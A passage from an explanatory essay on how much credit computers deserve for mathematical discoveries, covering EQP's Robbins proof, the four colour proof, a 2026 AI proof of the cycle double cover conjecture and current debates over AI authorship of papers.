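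Feng and colleagues also sort results into three levels of autonomy. At level H, people produce the core mathematics and the machine plays a minor part. At level C, both make essential contributions. At level A, the machine produces the core mathematics without essential human intervention, although people may still pose the question and write the paper.

The October proof belongs at level C if Winker's result counts as part of the solution. It could be level A if the question was only whether every Robbins algebra satisfies his second condition. The direct derivation of Huntington's equation is a better candidate for level A, though McCune's tuning leaves some doubt. A proof at either level would easily have satisfied the Leibniz Prize's rule that the computer play more than an auxiliary role.

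Winker's own work would be level H because he proved his results by hand, using insight from prover searches. Feng and colleagues assign that level when a machine merely inspired a person to have the key idea, even if the person would not have had it otherwise. By the same principle, it seems fair that vague encouragement from a person should not reduce a machine's credit, but Winker's condition was much more than encouragement.

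### Measuring how far a program was tuned

A card describes human help in words. In *The Effect of Input Knowledge on Creativity*, Colton, Pease and Ritchie (2001) tried to measure some of it with a formal version of the removal test. They were concerned about designers who add special rules to a program until it produces a result the designers already have in mind.

They start from what Graeme Ritchie calls the inspiring set, the known results that guided the designer. The program's valuable results then fall into two groups. R contains the reinventions, which were in the inspiring set, and C contains the valuable results that were not. Now remove some piece of the program's knowledge, K′, which might be a rule, a starting concept or a search parameter. Let D be the set of valuable results that the program no longer produces. The measure is

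ft(K′) = (number of results in both D and R) / (number of results in both D and C)

If removing a rule makes the program lose three reinventions and one new result, ft is 3. A value above 1 means the rule contributed more reinventions than new results. If the program loses some reinventions but no new results, the rule is completely fine-tuned, and ft is undefined because the formula would divide by zero.

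Two further measures describe the whole program. The first, m₁, is the fraction of its knowledge that belongs to some fine-tuned piece, and the second, m₂, is the highest value of ft for any piece. Both measures ignore a piece if a smaller part of it accounts for the same losses, so that irrelevant rules aren't counted. A program is tuned to some extent if m₁ is above 0 or m₂ is above 1.

AM is their main example. Its rule for turning bags into numbers apparently had no other purpose, so they concluded that its m₂ would be above 1. They also note that AM had more heuristics than the about 180 concepts it usually produced in a session. HR did better. Its designers added one rule so that it could reinvent a group theory concept, elements that are their own inverses, but in number theory the same rule led HR to the square numbers.

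These were informal judgments, because they did not calculate the measures for either program. They recommended the measures mainly to people writing new programs, who can record their inspiring set as they go. Reconstructing what Lenat had in mind in 1976 is much harder.

The measures work badly for EQP. Suppose K′ is the size limit of 70, and EQP would have failed without it. The lost result is a proof nobody had, so it belongs in C, and ft is 0/1. This is the best possible score, even though McCune chose the limit specifically for this problem. Putting the Robbins theorem in the inspiring set because McCune was aiming at it would be no better, since the first proof of an open conjecture would then count as a reinvention.

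The formula detects when a designer has built a known answer into a program. This was a serious worry with AM, because Lenat already knew most of what it found. Nobody can build in the answer to an open problem, but people may still supply some of the steps that lead to it. A scorer has to judge whether they did from the history of the runs.

### A two-page prompt for a two-page proof

By 2026 people could give such help in ordinary English. On 10 July, OpenAI published *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*, which settled a graph theory problem that had been open for about fifty years. Spencer notes in *AI solves 50 year old maths problem … in one hour!* that the company also released a version for the proof checker Lean.

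The conjecture is that every graph without a bridge has a collection of closed loops such that every line lies on exactly two of them. A bridge is a line whose removal would cut off part of the graph. For a graph made of the edges of a cube, the six square faces are suitable loops. A graph with a bridge can't have such a collection, because no loop passes through a bridge.

The proof works as follows:

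1. Known results reduce the problem to graphs in which three lines meet at every point. They also allow each line to have a label of three binary digits, never 000, so that the three labels at a point add up to 000 if 1 + 1 counts as 0. For example, the labels might be 100, 010 and 110.
2. Replace each label with a pair of strings that add up to it, so that every string appears at a point either twice or not at all. For the labels above, the pairs {000, 100}, {100, 110} and {000, 110} work.
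3. The lines that carry any given string now form closed loops, because a path that enters a point on that string can also leave on it. Every line carries two strings, so it lies on two loops.

Step 2 is easy at a single point, but it is difficult to make the choices so that both ends of every line agree on its pair. The proof turns this into a system of linear equations. It then shows that only a nonzero value of a certain sum could prevent a solution. Each relevant line counts twice in that sum, so in this arithmetic it is always 0.

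OpenAI attributes the proof entirely to its model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. It also released the instructions, in *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"*. They fill about two pages, as does the proof. Besides stating the problem, OpenAI told the model to:

- assume that a complete proof exists
- run up to 64 agents at once and start them on genuinely different approaches
- keep most agents from knowing which approach was currently in favour
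- abandon an approach that got stuck on a lemma as hard as the conjecture, unless someone had a new idea for it
- check every candidate proof for a list of specific errors
- use web searches for background and standard theorems, but not to look for a solution
- work for at least eight hours before giving up

The model needed less than an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*.

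Most of these instructions are about how to organise a search and would make equal sense for another conjecture. They resemble McCune's choice of search parameters, except that OpenAI wrote them down before the run. The phrase "this exact conjecture or benchmark" suggests that OpenAI may have adapted a prompt it also used elsewhere.

The instruction to assume a proof exists attracted the most attention. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* summed up the secret as "Tell it to believe in itself". The instruction did include information about the problem, that the conjecture is true, but OpenAI was guessing. McCune had made the same guess when he asked EQP only for a proof. The instruction probably stopped the model from spending time on counterexamples or replying that the problem was open.

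The list of errors is more mathematical. It includes using closed paths that repeat a line, and so are not really loops, and assuming a statement equivalent to the conjecture. Whoever wrote it knew how proofs of the conjecture tend to go wrong. The list helps to reject bad proofs but doesn't suggest how to prove the conjecture. The prompt also mentions "flow formulations", which is a hint because the labels in step 1 are a kind of flow, but the hint is weak because the prompt lists many other approaches.

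The prompt contains no counterpart to Winker's conditions. It does not suggest an intermediate statement or mention the theorem about flows that the proof depends on. GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra selected that theorem itself, whereas McCune selected Winker's condition for EQP. Both results were published human work, the flow theorem from the 1970s and Winker's from the 1980s, and mathematicians freely use published theorems without losing credit for what they prove.

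On OpenAI's account, the proof therefore meets Feng and colleagues' standard for level A more clearly than EQP's October run does. But McCune was more open about failed runs. He reported fourteen searches and the computer time they took, whereas neither of OpenAI's two documents gives the number of earlier attempts or shows what happened with a plainer prompt. OpenAI's staff did less than McCune if their first prompt worked, but if they rewrote it after dozens of failures, they were doing the same job as he did, adjusting wording where he adjusted numerical settings.

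## Whether exhaustive checking is discovery, tested on the four colour proof

EQP and GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra both had to find a proof. The programs in the four colour proof only had to determine whether each map fragment supplied by Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had a certain property. People therefore often say, mostly correctly, that mathematicians discovered the proof and a computer checked it. But the usual arguments for this view also imply that EQP deserves no credit, and they leave out some of what the computer did before 1976.

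### The plan of the proof

The plan goes back to Kempe, whose 1879 proof failed but whose strategy survived. Suppose some maps need five colours, and pick one with as few regions as possible. Four colours are then enough for every map with fewer regions. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, explains the two ideas that turn this into a contradiction:

- A configuration is a group of neighbouring regions. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every map contains at least one of them.
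- A configuration is reducible if any four-colouring of the rest of the map extends to it, either directly or after some swaps of colours. The smallest map that needs five colours can't contain a reducible configuration.

The smallest map that needs five colours would have to contain a configuration from every unavoidable set, but it cannot contain a reducible configuration. If every configuration in some unavoidable set is reducible, then no such map exists, and the theorem follows.

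It is enough to consider maps in which exactly three regions meet at each corner. Kempe showed that every such map has a region with two, three, four or five sides. A region with two or three sides is reducible because it has at most three neighbours, which leaves a colour free.

A region with four sides takes a little more work. Leave it blank, colour the rest of the map, and call its neighbours A, B, C and D in order. If renaming the colours doesn't count as a difference, there are four ways to colour this ring:

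- 1, 2, 1, 2
- 1, 2, 1, 3
- 1, 2, 3, 2
- 1, 2, 3, 4

All but the last leave a colour free for the blank region. In the last case, a swap along a Kempe chain frees one:

1. Start at A, which has colour 1, and collect every region reachable from it through regions of colours 1 and 3.
2. If C is not among them, swap colours 1 and 3 throughout this chain. A now has colour 3, as C does, so the blank region can take colour 1.
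3. If C is among them, a path of regions in colours 1 and 3 runs from A to C. Together with the blank region it forms a closed loop, with B on one side and D on the other. A chain in colours 2 and 4 that starts at B therefore can't reach D. Swap the colours in that chain. B now has colour 4, as D does, so the blank region can take colour 2.

Kempe thought that two swaps at once would deal with a five-sided region in the same way, but Heawood showed that the swaps can interfere with each other. Nobody could repair this step, so later mathematicians replaced the five-sided region in Kempe's list with larger configurations that contain one.

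They then needed a way to show that the new list was still unavoidable. Heesch's method of discharging does this, and Wilson illustrates it with a result that Paul Wernicke had reached in 1904. If no region has fewer than five sides, some five-sided region must touch either another five-sided region or a six-sided one. The proof supposes that this is false:

1. Give each region with k sides a charge of 6 − k. Five-sided regions get 1, six-sided regions get 0, and larger ones get negative charges. Euler's formula for maps implies that the charges add up to 12.
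2. Every neighbour of a five-sided region now has at least seven sides. Let each five-sided region give a fifth of a unit to each of its five neighbours, which brings its own charge down to 0.
3. A seven-sided region starts at −1, so it could end above 0 only with six or more five-sided neighbours. Two of those would have to touch, which the supposition rules out. Still larger regions start too low to get above 0.
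4. No region has a positive charge, yet the total is still 12. This is impossible, so the supposition was wrong.

There is no computer in this argument. Appel and Haken's version had far more rules for moving charge, but the principle was the same.

### From four colourings to 199,291

The reducibility test gets harder as the ring of regions around a configuration grows. A ring of n regions has (3ⁿ + 15)/24 essentially different colourings if n is even and (3ⁿ − 3)/24 if n is odd, so each extra region roughly triples the number.

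| Regions in the ring | Essentially different colourings |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 31 |
| 8 | 274 |
| 10 | 2,461 |
| 12 | 22,144 |
| 14 | 199,291 |
| 18 | 16,142,521 |

In 1913, George Birkhoff dealt by hand with a ring of six regions around a diamond of four five-sided regions. Sixteen of the ring's 31 colourings extend to the diamond directly, and the other fifteen need swaps. Thomas works through one of the fifteen, in which the ring has the colours 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2. The argument resembles the one for four neighbours. A swap of colours 1 and 4 from the first region works unless a chain blocks it, in which case that chain guarantees that a swap of colours 2 and 3 from the second region will work.

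For some colourings, the available swaps lead only to other colourings that don't extend directly. A program can settle these only by using colourings it has already settled, so it can go through the list repeatedly until every colouring is settled or a pass settles no new ones. If any remain unsettled, the configuration may still be reducible by another method, which replaces it with something smaller instead of deleting it.

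None of this is hard to understand, but there is an enormous amount of it. Appel and Haken estimated that a person working forty hours a week would need about five years to check one of the harder configurations by hand.

### Who did what

Heesch contributed much more than discharging. He came to believe that an unavoidable set of reducible configurations existed, and that its members would be fairly small but very numerous. Haken, then a student, heard him lecture on this in Kiel in 1948 and remembered him mentioning about ten thousand cases, of which five hundred were done, at roughly one a day.

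In the mid-1960s Karl Dürre, a schoolteacher with a mathematics degree, turned one of Heesch's reducibility tests into a computer program. On the computer in Hanover, testing a configuration with a ring of twelve might take six hours, and one with a ring of thirteen up to 61 hours. Heesch and Dürre could not test rings of fourteen until they gained access to a faster computer in the United States.

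Most people at the time collected reducible configurations and hoped to assemble an unavoidable set from them. Haken instead looked first for an unavoidable set whose members were likely to be reducible, and left the testing until the end. Heesch had made this possible by noticing three features that seemed to prevent a configuration from being reducible and that people or a quick program could spot without running the full test.

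Appel, an experienced programmer, joined Haken in 1972. Their first programs carried out a discharging procedure and printed the configurations that turned up near regions with positive charge, but did not test reducibility. The output was enormous and repetitive, so about every two weeks Appel and Haken changed the procedure or the program and ran it again. They then spent more than a year proving on paper that their method would always produce a finite set.

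Late in 1975 Appel and Haken found that charge was getting stuck behind barriers of six-sided regions, so they decided to let it jump over them. According to Wilson, reprogramming this would have been horrendous, so they carried out the final discharging by hand. It had 487 rules and required them to examine about 10,000 neighbourhoods of positively charged regions. Meanwhile the computer spent about 1,200 hours testing some 2,000 configurations for reducibility, with programs based partly on an efficient method by John Koch, a graduate student.

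Working by hand let them improve the rules as they went, and they managed to keep every ring to fourteen regions or fewer. Keeping the rings small probably did more for the proof than any improvement in the machine. An earlier procedure by Heesch had led to rings of up to eighteen regions, and computing time grew about fourfold with each extra region, so an eighteen-ring would have taken about 256 times as long as a fourteen-ring.

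In an interview quoted in the University of Illinois Library's *four color fest*, Haken called himself and his colleagues the fifth generation to work on the problem, "so four-fifths had been done by others".

### Why the number of configurations varies

Accounts of the proof differ on the number of configurations. The preprint of July 1976 had 1,936. Appel and Haken then noticed that some appeared twice and that others were unnecessary because they contained a smaller configuration already on the list. The published version had 1,482, and they later reduced this to 1,405. Thomas gives 1,476. The blog post *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* gives 1,834, which matches none of the totals in Wilson's history.

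These differences don't affect the theorem, because many different sets would work. Appel saw no point in finding the smallest set. He explained that it made no sense to replace twelve configurations with one if the twelve took five minutes to test and the one took two hours.

Two later proofs used the same general plan with quite different sets. Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1997), in *The Four-Colour Theorem*, needed less than half as many configurations. John Steinberger's *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) used more because it allowed only the simpler kind of reducibility, in which the configuration is deleted and not replaced. Wilson compares the three:

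| Proof | Configurations | Discharging rules | Largest ring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appel and Haken | 1,482 | 487 | 14 |
| Robertson and colleagues | 633 | 32 | 14 |
| Steinberger | 2,832 | 42 | 16 |

### Testing the argument against discovery

The argument that the computer discovered nothing usually relies on the premises that the list of cases was finite, that people set the procedure in advance, and that the machine could only output yes or no.

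Scientific American's *How a Doodler’s Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math* calls getting from infinitely many maps to a finite list "a key step toward a solution". People took that step, but they were still building the list when they began using the computer. Appel and Haken tested awkward configurations as they went, and gave each one a time limit of ninety minutes on one IBM computer or thirty on a faster one. If the program had not shown by then that a configuration was reducible, they replaced it with others. The computer's failures therefore helped to determine the final list. Robertson and colleagues also tested far more configurations than they used, around 14,000 according to *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations*.

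Finiteness is also a weak reason for denying that something is a discovery. The computer scientist Marijn Heule turns mathematical statements into something like Sudoku puzzles for computers to solve. A Sudoku grid can be filled in only finitely many ways, but some Sudoku puzzles are still hard. Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Computer-assisted proofs* describes Heule's proofs as going beyond what any human can do.

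The premise that people fixed the procedure is true of every program, so using it to deny credit would rule out every machine, including EQP. *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* argues that the mainframe did not generate the four colour proof but "simply executed" its program. The post considers OpenAI's recent Navier–Stokes proof not entirely different, though it acknowledges that the computers there did higher-level tasks that people had programmed less directly.

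The premise could be narrowed to say that Appel and Haken knew in advance how the program would go about its task. This is true of the reducibility tests, but Appel and Haken denied it of the earlier discharging programs. In a passage that Wilson quotes, they recalled that by early 1975 the computer was combining the tricks they had taught it into complex strategies, often "far more clever than those we would have tried", and that it began to teach them how to proceed. They thought it had "surpassed its creators" in some of the intellectual parts of the task as well as the mechanical ones.

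This testimony is important because Appel and Haken were giving away credit they could have kept. But it is vague, since the passage doesn't describe any of these strategies, and they put the words "taught" and "intellectual" in quotation marks. A program that applies many simple rules to thousands of configurations can easily surprise the people who wrote it without having anything they would call an idea. Appel and Haken also carried out the final discharging by hand, so whatever the program had found entered the proof only through what they had learned from it. The fairest conclusion is that the experiments shaped the method, but nobody can now measure how much.

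The remaining premise is that the machine could only return yes or no. This fits the reducibility tests, at least as people used them, but not the exploratory runs, which printed long lists of configurations that Appel and Haken had not thought of. Hurwitz's computer also did little more than return a yes or no for each candidate, yet it found two record primes.

In September 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto found a configuration with a ring of fourteen, later known as the horseshoe, and showed that the four colour theorem would follow if this one configuration passed the simpler reducibility test. Heesch recognised it from his list of configurations that had passed, and rumours of a proof spread. Shimamoto still asked for a second check, and a 26-hour computer run showed that the horseshoe failed the test.

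If the answer had been yes, the computer would have completed the proof of a famous theorem, but it would be strange to say that it had discovered the proof, because the idea that made one answer so valuable would have been Shimamoto's. The same reasoning applies to the 2,000 answers of 1976. They were indispensable, and Appel and Haken learned something from each, but the answers' value came from a discharging argument that the computer had not made.

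### Knowing the theorem and deserving the credit

Much of the controversy after 1976 was about a separate question, whether mathematicians knew the theorem by proof. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that they did not, at least in the traditional sense of "proof". He did not doubt the theorem, but he thought a proof convinces mathematicians because they can go through it, and nobody could go through the reducibility tests. In his view, accepting the tests meant accepting the result of a kind of experiment. He imagined Martian mathematicians who trust a genius called Simon so completely that "Simon says" becomes a legitimate step in their proofs, and asked how an appeal to a computer differs from that.

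Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people check one. An argument too long to read is harder to verify, but it is still a proof. On this view, mathematicians had adopted a new method of checking and kept their old concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, also in 1980, agreed with Tymoczko that a computer proof relies on assumptions about the physical world, such as that the machine ran the program correctly. But they denied that this was new, since anyone who accepts a long hand calculation also assumes that the person made no slips.

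The history of the proof mostly supports Detlefsen and Luker. Appel's daughter Laurel went through 700 pages of the handwritten part in the summer of 1976 and found about 800 mistakes, mostly typographical. When Robertson and colleagues decided in 1993 to convince themselves that the theorem was true, they thought the reliance on a computer "may be a necessary evil". They were more disturbed that, as far as they knew, nobody had independently checked all of the part meant to be checked by hand. The most thorough attempt that Thomas knew of was by Ulrich Schmidt, who checked about 40 per cent of the discharging argument in a year for his master's thesis.

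Whether the four colour result was an ordinary proof does not determine who deserves credit for it. Someone could agree with Tymoczko that the computer provided only strong evidence and still give it all the credit for that evidence, or agree with Teller that the result was an ordinary proof and still regard the computer as a calculator. People nevertheless confused the two questions. One head of a mathematics department refused to let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students. He objected that they had used "a totally inappropriate means", but he also accepted that they had solved the problem, complaining that no first-rate mathematician would now work on it because nobody else could be the first to solve it.

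Ian Stewart also complained that the proof did not explain why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations exists, so the answer looked like "a kind of monstrous coincidence". This objection may remain however thoroughly the proof is checked. It concerns the proof as mathematics, and would be just as strong if people had done the computer's work by hand.

### What the later proofs settled

Robertson and three colleagues spent about a week on the details of the original proof, gave up, and took a year to produce their own. They still used a computer to test reducibility. For the discharging part, they wrote the argument in a formal language, so a person could check it in a few months or a computer in a few minutes. Thomas, one of the four, reports that two of his students independently verified the two computer parts, and that a student of Bojan Mohar's confirmed both with his own programs.

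The programs, compilers and hardware could all still have contained errors. Thomas admitted that people had to take the compilers and hardware on faith, but he thought a computer error that appeared identically on every system was far less likely than a human error in the same amount of case-checking.

Georges Gonthier removed most of the remaining doubt in 2005, when he finished a version of the whole argument, not just the programs, that the proof checker Coq could verify. Wilson dates this to September 2004 and puts it at some sixty thousand lines. A sceptic now has to doubt Coq, which people use for many other purposes, or Gonthier's definitions of a map and a colouring, which are short enough to read. Gonthier verified the 1997 proof, not Appel and Haken's, so his work confirms the theorem but can't show that every page of their argument was right.

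None of this changes who discovered the proof in 1976. Computers did a larger share of the work in 1997, when they also verified the discharging, and Coq checked every step of Gonthier's version, but neither seems to give a machine a greater claim to the discovery. In *Formal Proof*, Gonthier jokes that Appel and Haken's triumph had "a hint of defeat" because they'd had a computer do the proof for them. By the standard he applied in 2005, the 1976 computer had not even done all of the checking.

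### EQP and the word "creative"

On 10 December 1996 The New York Times reported that the program EQP had produced a major proof, that of the Robbins conjecture, which "would have been called creative if a human had thought of it". Larry Wos told the paper that the result was a sign of "reasoning power". Obermiller (1997), in a profile of Wos for the University of Chicago's magazine, wrote that some people said the computer had "creatively solved" the problem.

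Some readers were unimpressed. Burkhead pointed out on the day of the report that people had given the program its conjecture, and he placed the problem on the fringe between mathematics proper and logic. Dubuque (1996) reposted an old essay of his about intuition and brute force in chess and mathematics, commenting that "nothing new needs to be said". The Times had also made EQP look more exceptional than it was by calling the conjectures that computers had previously proved easy. Argonne National Laboratory, EQP's home, corrected this, saying that many of the earlier proofs were quite difficult.

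The Times's test depends only on the finished proof. People would call a person's unexpected fifteen-line derivation creative because nobody can try millions of alternatives by hand, so the person must have had a good idea. EQP could try them, so the same fifteen lines are much weaker evidence of an idea. The test is also misleading about the four colour proof. If people had somehow tested 2,000 configurations by hand, everyone would have called them diligent and overlooked the discharging, which was the creative part of the work.

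But it would be unfair to call EQP's search mere brute force. Early theorem provers derived everything they could from the facts they were given, and Obermiller compares them to a stranger crossing Chicago without a map. Wos had spent over thirty years on the problem of the useless conclusions this produced. One of his remedies was to stop a program from drawing conclusions from general information alone, so that each step had some connection with the goal. EQP's October run gained little from that rule but depended on other restrictions, which McCune had to choose well.

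Marciszewski mentions that McCune compared his proof with the four colour proof in a draft press release. The US Department of Energy, which funded the work, drew what is probably the same contrast between earlier attempts on famous theorems, which had relied on special-purpose software, and EQP, a general-purpose program whose proof was short enough for people or independent programs to verify. Hurd went further and called it the first checkable computer proof of a theorem on which real mathematicians had failed.

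Generality matters because a program built around one problem may contain part of the answer, and Appel and Haken's programs contained mostly Heesch's theory. Still, a general program doesn't necessarily discover anything. Coq is at least as general as EQP, and in Gonthier's project it only checked the proof.

### What separates searching from checking

The amount of work does not distinguish the four colour tests from EQP's successful run. The tests took 1,200 hours, or fifty days, while EQP's run took eight days on a computer twenty years newer.

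EQP's problem allowed infinitely many equations, but McCune's size limit of 70 symbols meant that only finitely many could appear in the run, though still far too many to go through. More importantly, going through them all without finding a proof would not have ruled one out, because a proof might have needed a longer equation. When Appel and Haken's computer reached the end of its list, the four colour theorem was proved, because they had shown that the list was unavoidable. A successful search needs no such guarantee, because the derivation it returns is a proof however much of the space remains unexplored.

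A proof's readability reveals little about what the machine did to get it. Readability seems important because people notice it first. Anyone with some patience can follow EQP's fifteen lines, and nobody can follow 199,291 colourings. But routine procedures can produce readable proofs. Wang's program for propositional logic never had to guess, and it printed proofs of a few lines. Heule's computers do have to search for solutions, and people have called the resulting proofs "disgusting". Readability does bear on Tymoczko's question, and on whether mathematicians learn anything.

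McCune had specified exactly what would count as success for EQP, just as Appel and Haken had for their program, but he had left the route open. When EQP started, nobody could have said which equations would lead to the contradiction, how many steps it would take, or whether EQP would ever reach it. In a reducibility test, by contrast, people knew every colouring the program would consider and every kind of swap it could try, and only the outcome was unknown.

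This criterion is a matter of degree, since a long enough routine calculation also includes steps that nobody foresaw. But it is a better guide than size or readability, and it applies to parts of a project as well as to the whole. By this criterion, the computer's best claim to have helped discover the four colour proof comes from the exploratory runs between 1972 and 1975, when Appel and Haken did not know what configurations it would print or what they would learn from them. The published proof includes the 1,200 hours of testing but not those runs.

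## Authorship, responsibility and naming

Appel, Haken and Koch signed the papers on the four colour proof. They listed no computer as an author, although Appel and Haken thought their program had surpassed them in places. A name at the top of a paper can indicate three kinds of credit:

- production: the person came up with the key content
- responsibility: the person answers for the paper if something in it is wrong
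- honour: the person gets the prizes, the promotions and perhaps a theorem with their name on it

A human mathematician who produces a result usually also answers for it and is honoured for it, but not always. In 2011 an anonymous poster on the internet forum 4chan proved a lower bound on the length of superpermutations, which are strings that contain every ordering of n symbols as an unbroken block. For example, 123121321 contains all six orderings of 1, 2 and 3. The poster showed that such a string needs at least n! + (n − 1)! + (n − 2)! + n − 3 symbols, which is 9 when n is 3. Robin Houston, Jay Pantone and Vince Vatter wrote up the proof in 2018 and listed "Anonymous 4chan Poster" as the first author. The poster produced the key content, but the other three have to answer for the paper, and the poster can't be honoured by name because nobody knows who it was.

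In 1958, Simon and Newell forecast that a computer would "discover and prove" an important new theorem, but they did not say who would be named as the author. If a program had found such a theorem and its proof in 1966, the forecast would have come true even if a professor had published them under his own name. Listing a computer as the author of the professor's own work would not have fulfilled it.

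### Bylines and names before 2025

Doron Zeilberger has listed his computer as an author since about 1990, under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad, Hebrew for "three B one", after the AT&T 3B1 he was using. *A very short proof of Dixon's theorem* (1990) names Ekhad as its only author and reproves a formula known since about 1900. The 1997 paper on Conway's lost theorem, which concerns the sequence 1, 11, 21, 1211, lists Ekhad and Zeilberger as joint authors.

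McCune published his solution of the Robbins problem in the same year and was its only author, although EQP had found the proof. Bylines are therefore a poor guide to who discovered what, since they would credit Zeilberger's computer with a theorem that Conway had already proved and deny EQP credit for one that was still open. They differ because Zeilberger and McCune had different customs for naming programs as authors. Decades earlier, Newell, Shaw and Simon had also named their program, the Logic Theorist, as an author of the paper that a journal rejected.

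Beeson remarked that people seemed reluctant to rename the Robbins conjecture "EQP's theorem". This need not reflect prejudice against machines, because mathematicians treat each other the same way, which makes a theorem's name poor evidence of who proved it. Fermat's Last Theorem is still named after Fermat, not Wiles, and L'Hôpital's rule came from Johann Bernoulli, whom L'Hôpital paid for his discoveries.

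### Who signed in 2026

These customs affected few papers until 2026, when AI use in mathematics became common. The share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, according to Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*. In August, 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that by late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI. It describes three conflicting practices: many mathematicians reserve credit for humans, OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

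The main statement of the first view is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed and more than 3,300 people had signed by the end of July. It recommends that credit and responsibility "should not be given to automated systems". It also lists among the values of mathematics that results have specific authors, who take credit for the discovery and responsibility for its correctness. This treats producing a result and taking responsibility for it as inseparable, which they nearly always were when only people could prove theorems.

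The Leiden Declaration adds that AI may obscure "the collective human labor behind a result" but does not replace it. That is true in the sense that a language model learns from what people have written, but so does a doctoral student, and we don't usually credit the student's theorem to the people who wrote the student's textbooks. The mathematician Geordie Williamson signed the declaration but commented beside his name that allowing only human authorship was already "unrealistic".

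OpenAI has given two quite different reasons for signing as a company. In May 2026 it released a disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture with "OpenAI" as the only author. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected after a blogger named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) reports that he said the whole company had achieved the result, and that it was wrong to single out the people at the end of the funnel. He wanted to share the credit among more people.

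By August the reason had changed. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes the first groups known not to be "sofic", which roughly means that finite systems cannot approximate them. OpenAI said that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the result came about. It said its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and would take responsibility for correctness, but the model had produced the mathematical arguments. This statement distinguishes who produced the work from who is responsible for it more clearly than most bylines do.

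Anthropic's practice of listing Claude as an author is harder to interpret, because it indicates that the model did something substantial but not what. The announcement of the Riemann hypothesis proof is similarly unclear about Claude's contribution. According to Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026), Alpöge posted four pages on his personal website announcing that he had proved the hypothesis "working with Claude", and published a formal proof of 17 million lines the same day. The quoted phrase could describe an equal collaboration or one in which either party had all the ideas. To decide how much of the proof was Claude's, a scorer would need something like Feng and colleagues' interaction card.

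Many publishers would reject both companies' bylines. Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University who helped write the Leiden Declaration, quotes the rules of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*. Every author must be an identifiable human being, have made a substantial intellectual contribution, and take full responsibility for the content. The ACM doesn't allow collective authorship either, so it would reject "OpenAI" as well as "Claude".

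If a machine produced all the mathematics, these rules, strictly applied, could leave a correct and important paper with no eligible author. The machine is ineligible because it isn't human, and a person who merely vouches for the proof may be ineligible because vouching is not a substantial intellectual contribution. Harris expects that OpenAI would have to name people to publish in an ACM journal, and the staff who prepared the manuscripts might qualify. The ACM also bars anonymous authors, which would exclude the 4chan poster, but nobody would infer from this that the poster had not found the proof.

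### The argument from accountability

Feng and colleagues decided not to list their system Aletheia as an author, although the case for doing so was unusually strong. Aletheia worked out a general method for computing eigenweights, which are constants in arithmetic geometry, using techniques from algebraic combinatorics that were unfamiliar to the mathematicians who had posed the problem. The system produced all the mathematical content of the paper, but a human wrote the final version and signed it.

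Their argument is roughly this:

1. The author of a mathematics paper is accountable for everything in it.
2. That includes the exposition and the attributions as well as the proofs.
3. A proof checker can guarantee that a proof is correct, but not that the paper credits earlier work properly.
4. Only humans can bear this kind of responsibility.
5. So only humans should be authors, even when a machine's contribution would traditionally have earned a co-authorship.

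The third step is the most useful because it explains why better proof checkers will not solve the problem. For example, OpenAI's model formalized every argument for its ten results in Lean, but within days Miller (2026), a mathematician at Yeshiva University, wrote in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* that OpenAI "seriously underperforms (to put it diplomatically)" at crediting earlier work. OpenAI had promised to take responsibility for correctness, but Miller's complaint was about attribution.

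Gowers, in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, gives the best objection to this argument.

Gowers imagines an AI that reads the literature, picks its own problems, solves them and formalizes the solutions, so that nobody seriously doubts they are correct. In that case, he writes, "there would be nothing for a human to take credit for or responsibility for". A person who signed such a paper would be accountable for work they had neither done nor needed to check. He does not think any human should get credit for the solution to the unit distance problem, although people explained it very well and the model relied on difficult human mathematics.

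Feng and colleagues could reply that somebody still has to answer for the attributions. Gowers answers that worry in two ways: language models may get better at revealing their sources, and people may stop caring so much about who owns a theorem, just as nobody minds that most stars aren't named after astronomers. Miller's complaint suggests the first had not happened by August. The second would remove much of the need for attribution, but it would require a large change in how mathematicians find jobs.

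A reader also made a simpler objection in reply to Silicon Reckoner. The ACM already requires every author to take responsibility for the whole paper, so a human author who listed a machine as a co-author would still be responsible for the machine's part. This seems right. The need for accountability is a good reason to require at least one human author, but not to exclude the machine.

Harris doubts that argument can settle the question. In Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, he describes authorship as a social convention and the Leiden position as a political choice. His best evidence comes from particle physics, where the historian Peter Galison studied how large collaborations choose their authors. In 1988 one collaboration at Stanford decided to list all its physicists on every physics paper but add its engineers only to the first. A 1994 policy at another detector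 required twelve hours of work a week for authorship. Readers can learn very little about who had the key idea from an author list compiled under such rules.

Harris would personally give authorship only to something that intends to be an author. If a pile of blocks fell and by chance spelled out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the blocks would not be its author. They would not have discovered it either, because they were not looking for anything and would have fallen the same way whatever they spelled. EQP, by contrast, tested each equation against its goal and stopped when it found a contradiction. On that basis, one can credit it with finding a proof without deciding whether it had intentions.

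His other example is the leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal. Courts spent decades deciding who was responsible for the deaths, and nobody suggested that the tank was. This is a good argument against holding machines responsible. It also shows that who is responsible for something is a separate question from what produced it, since everyone agreed that the gas had come from the tank.

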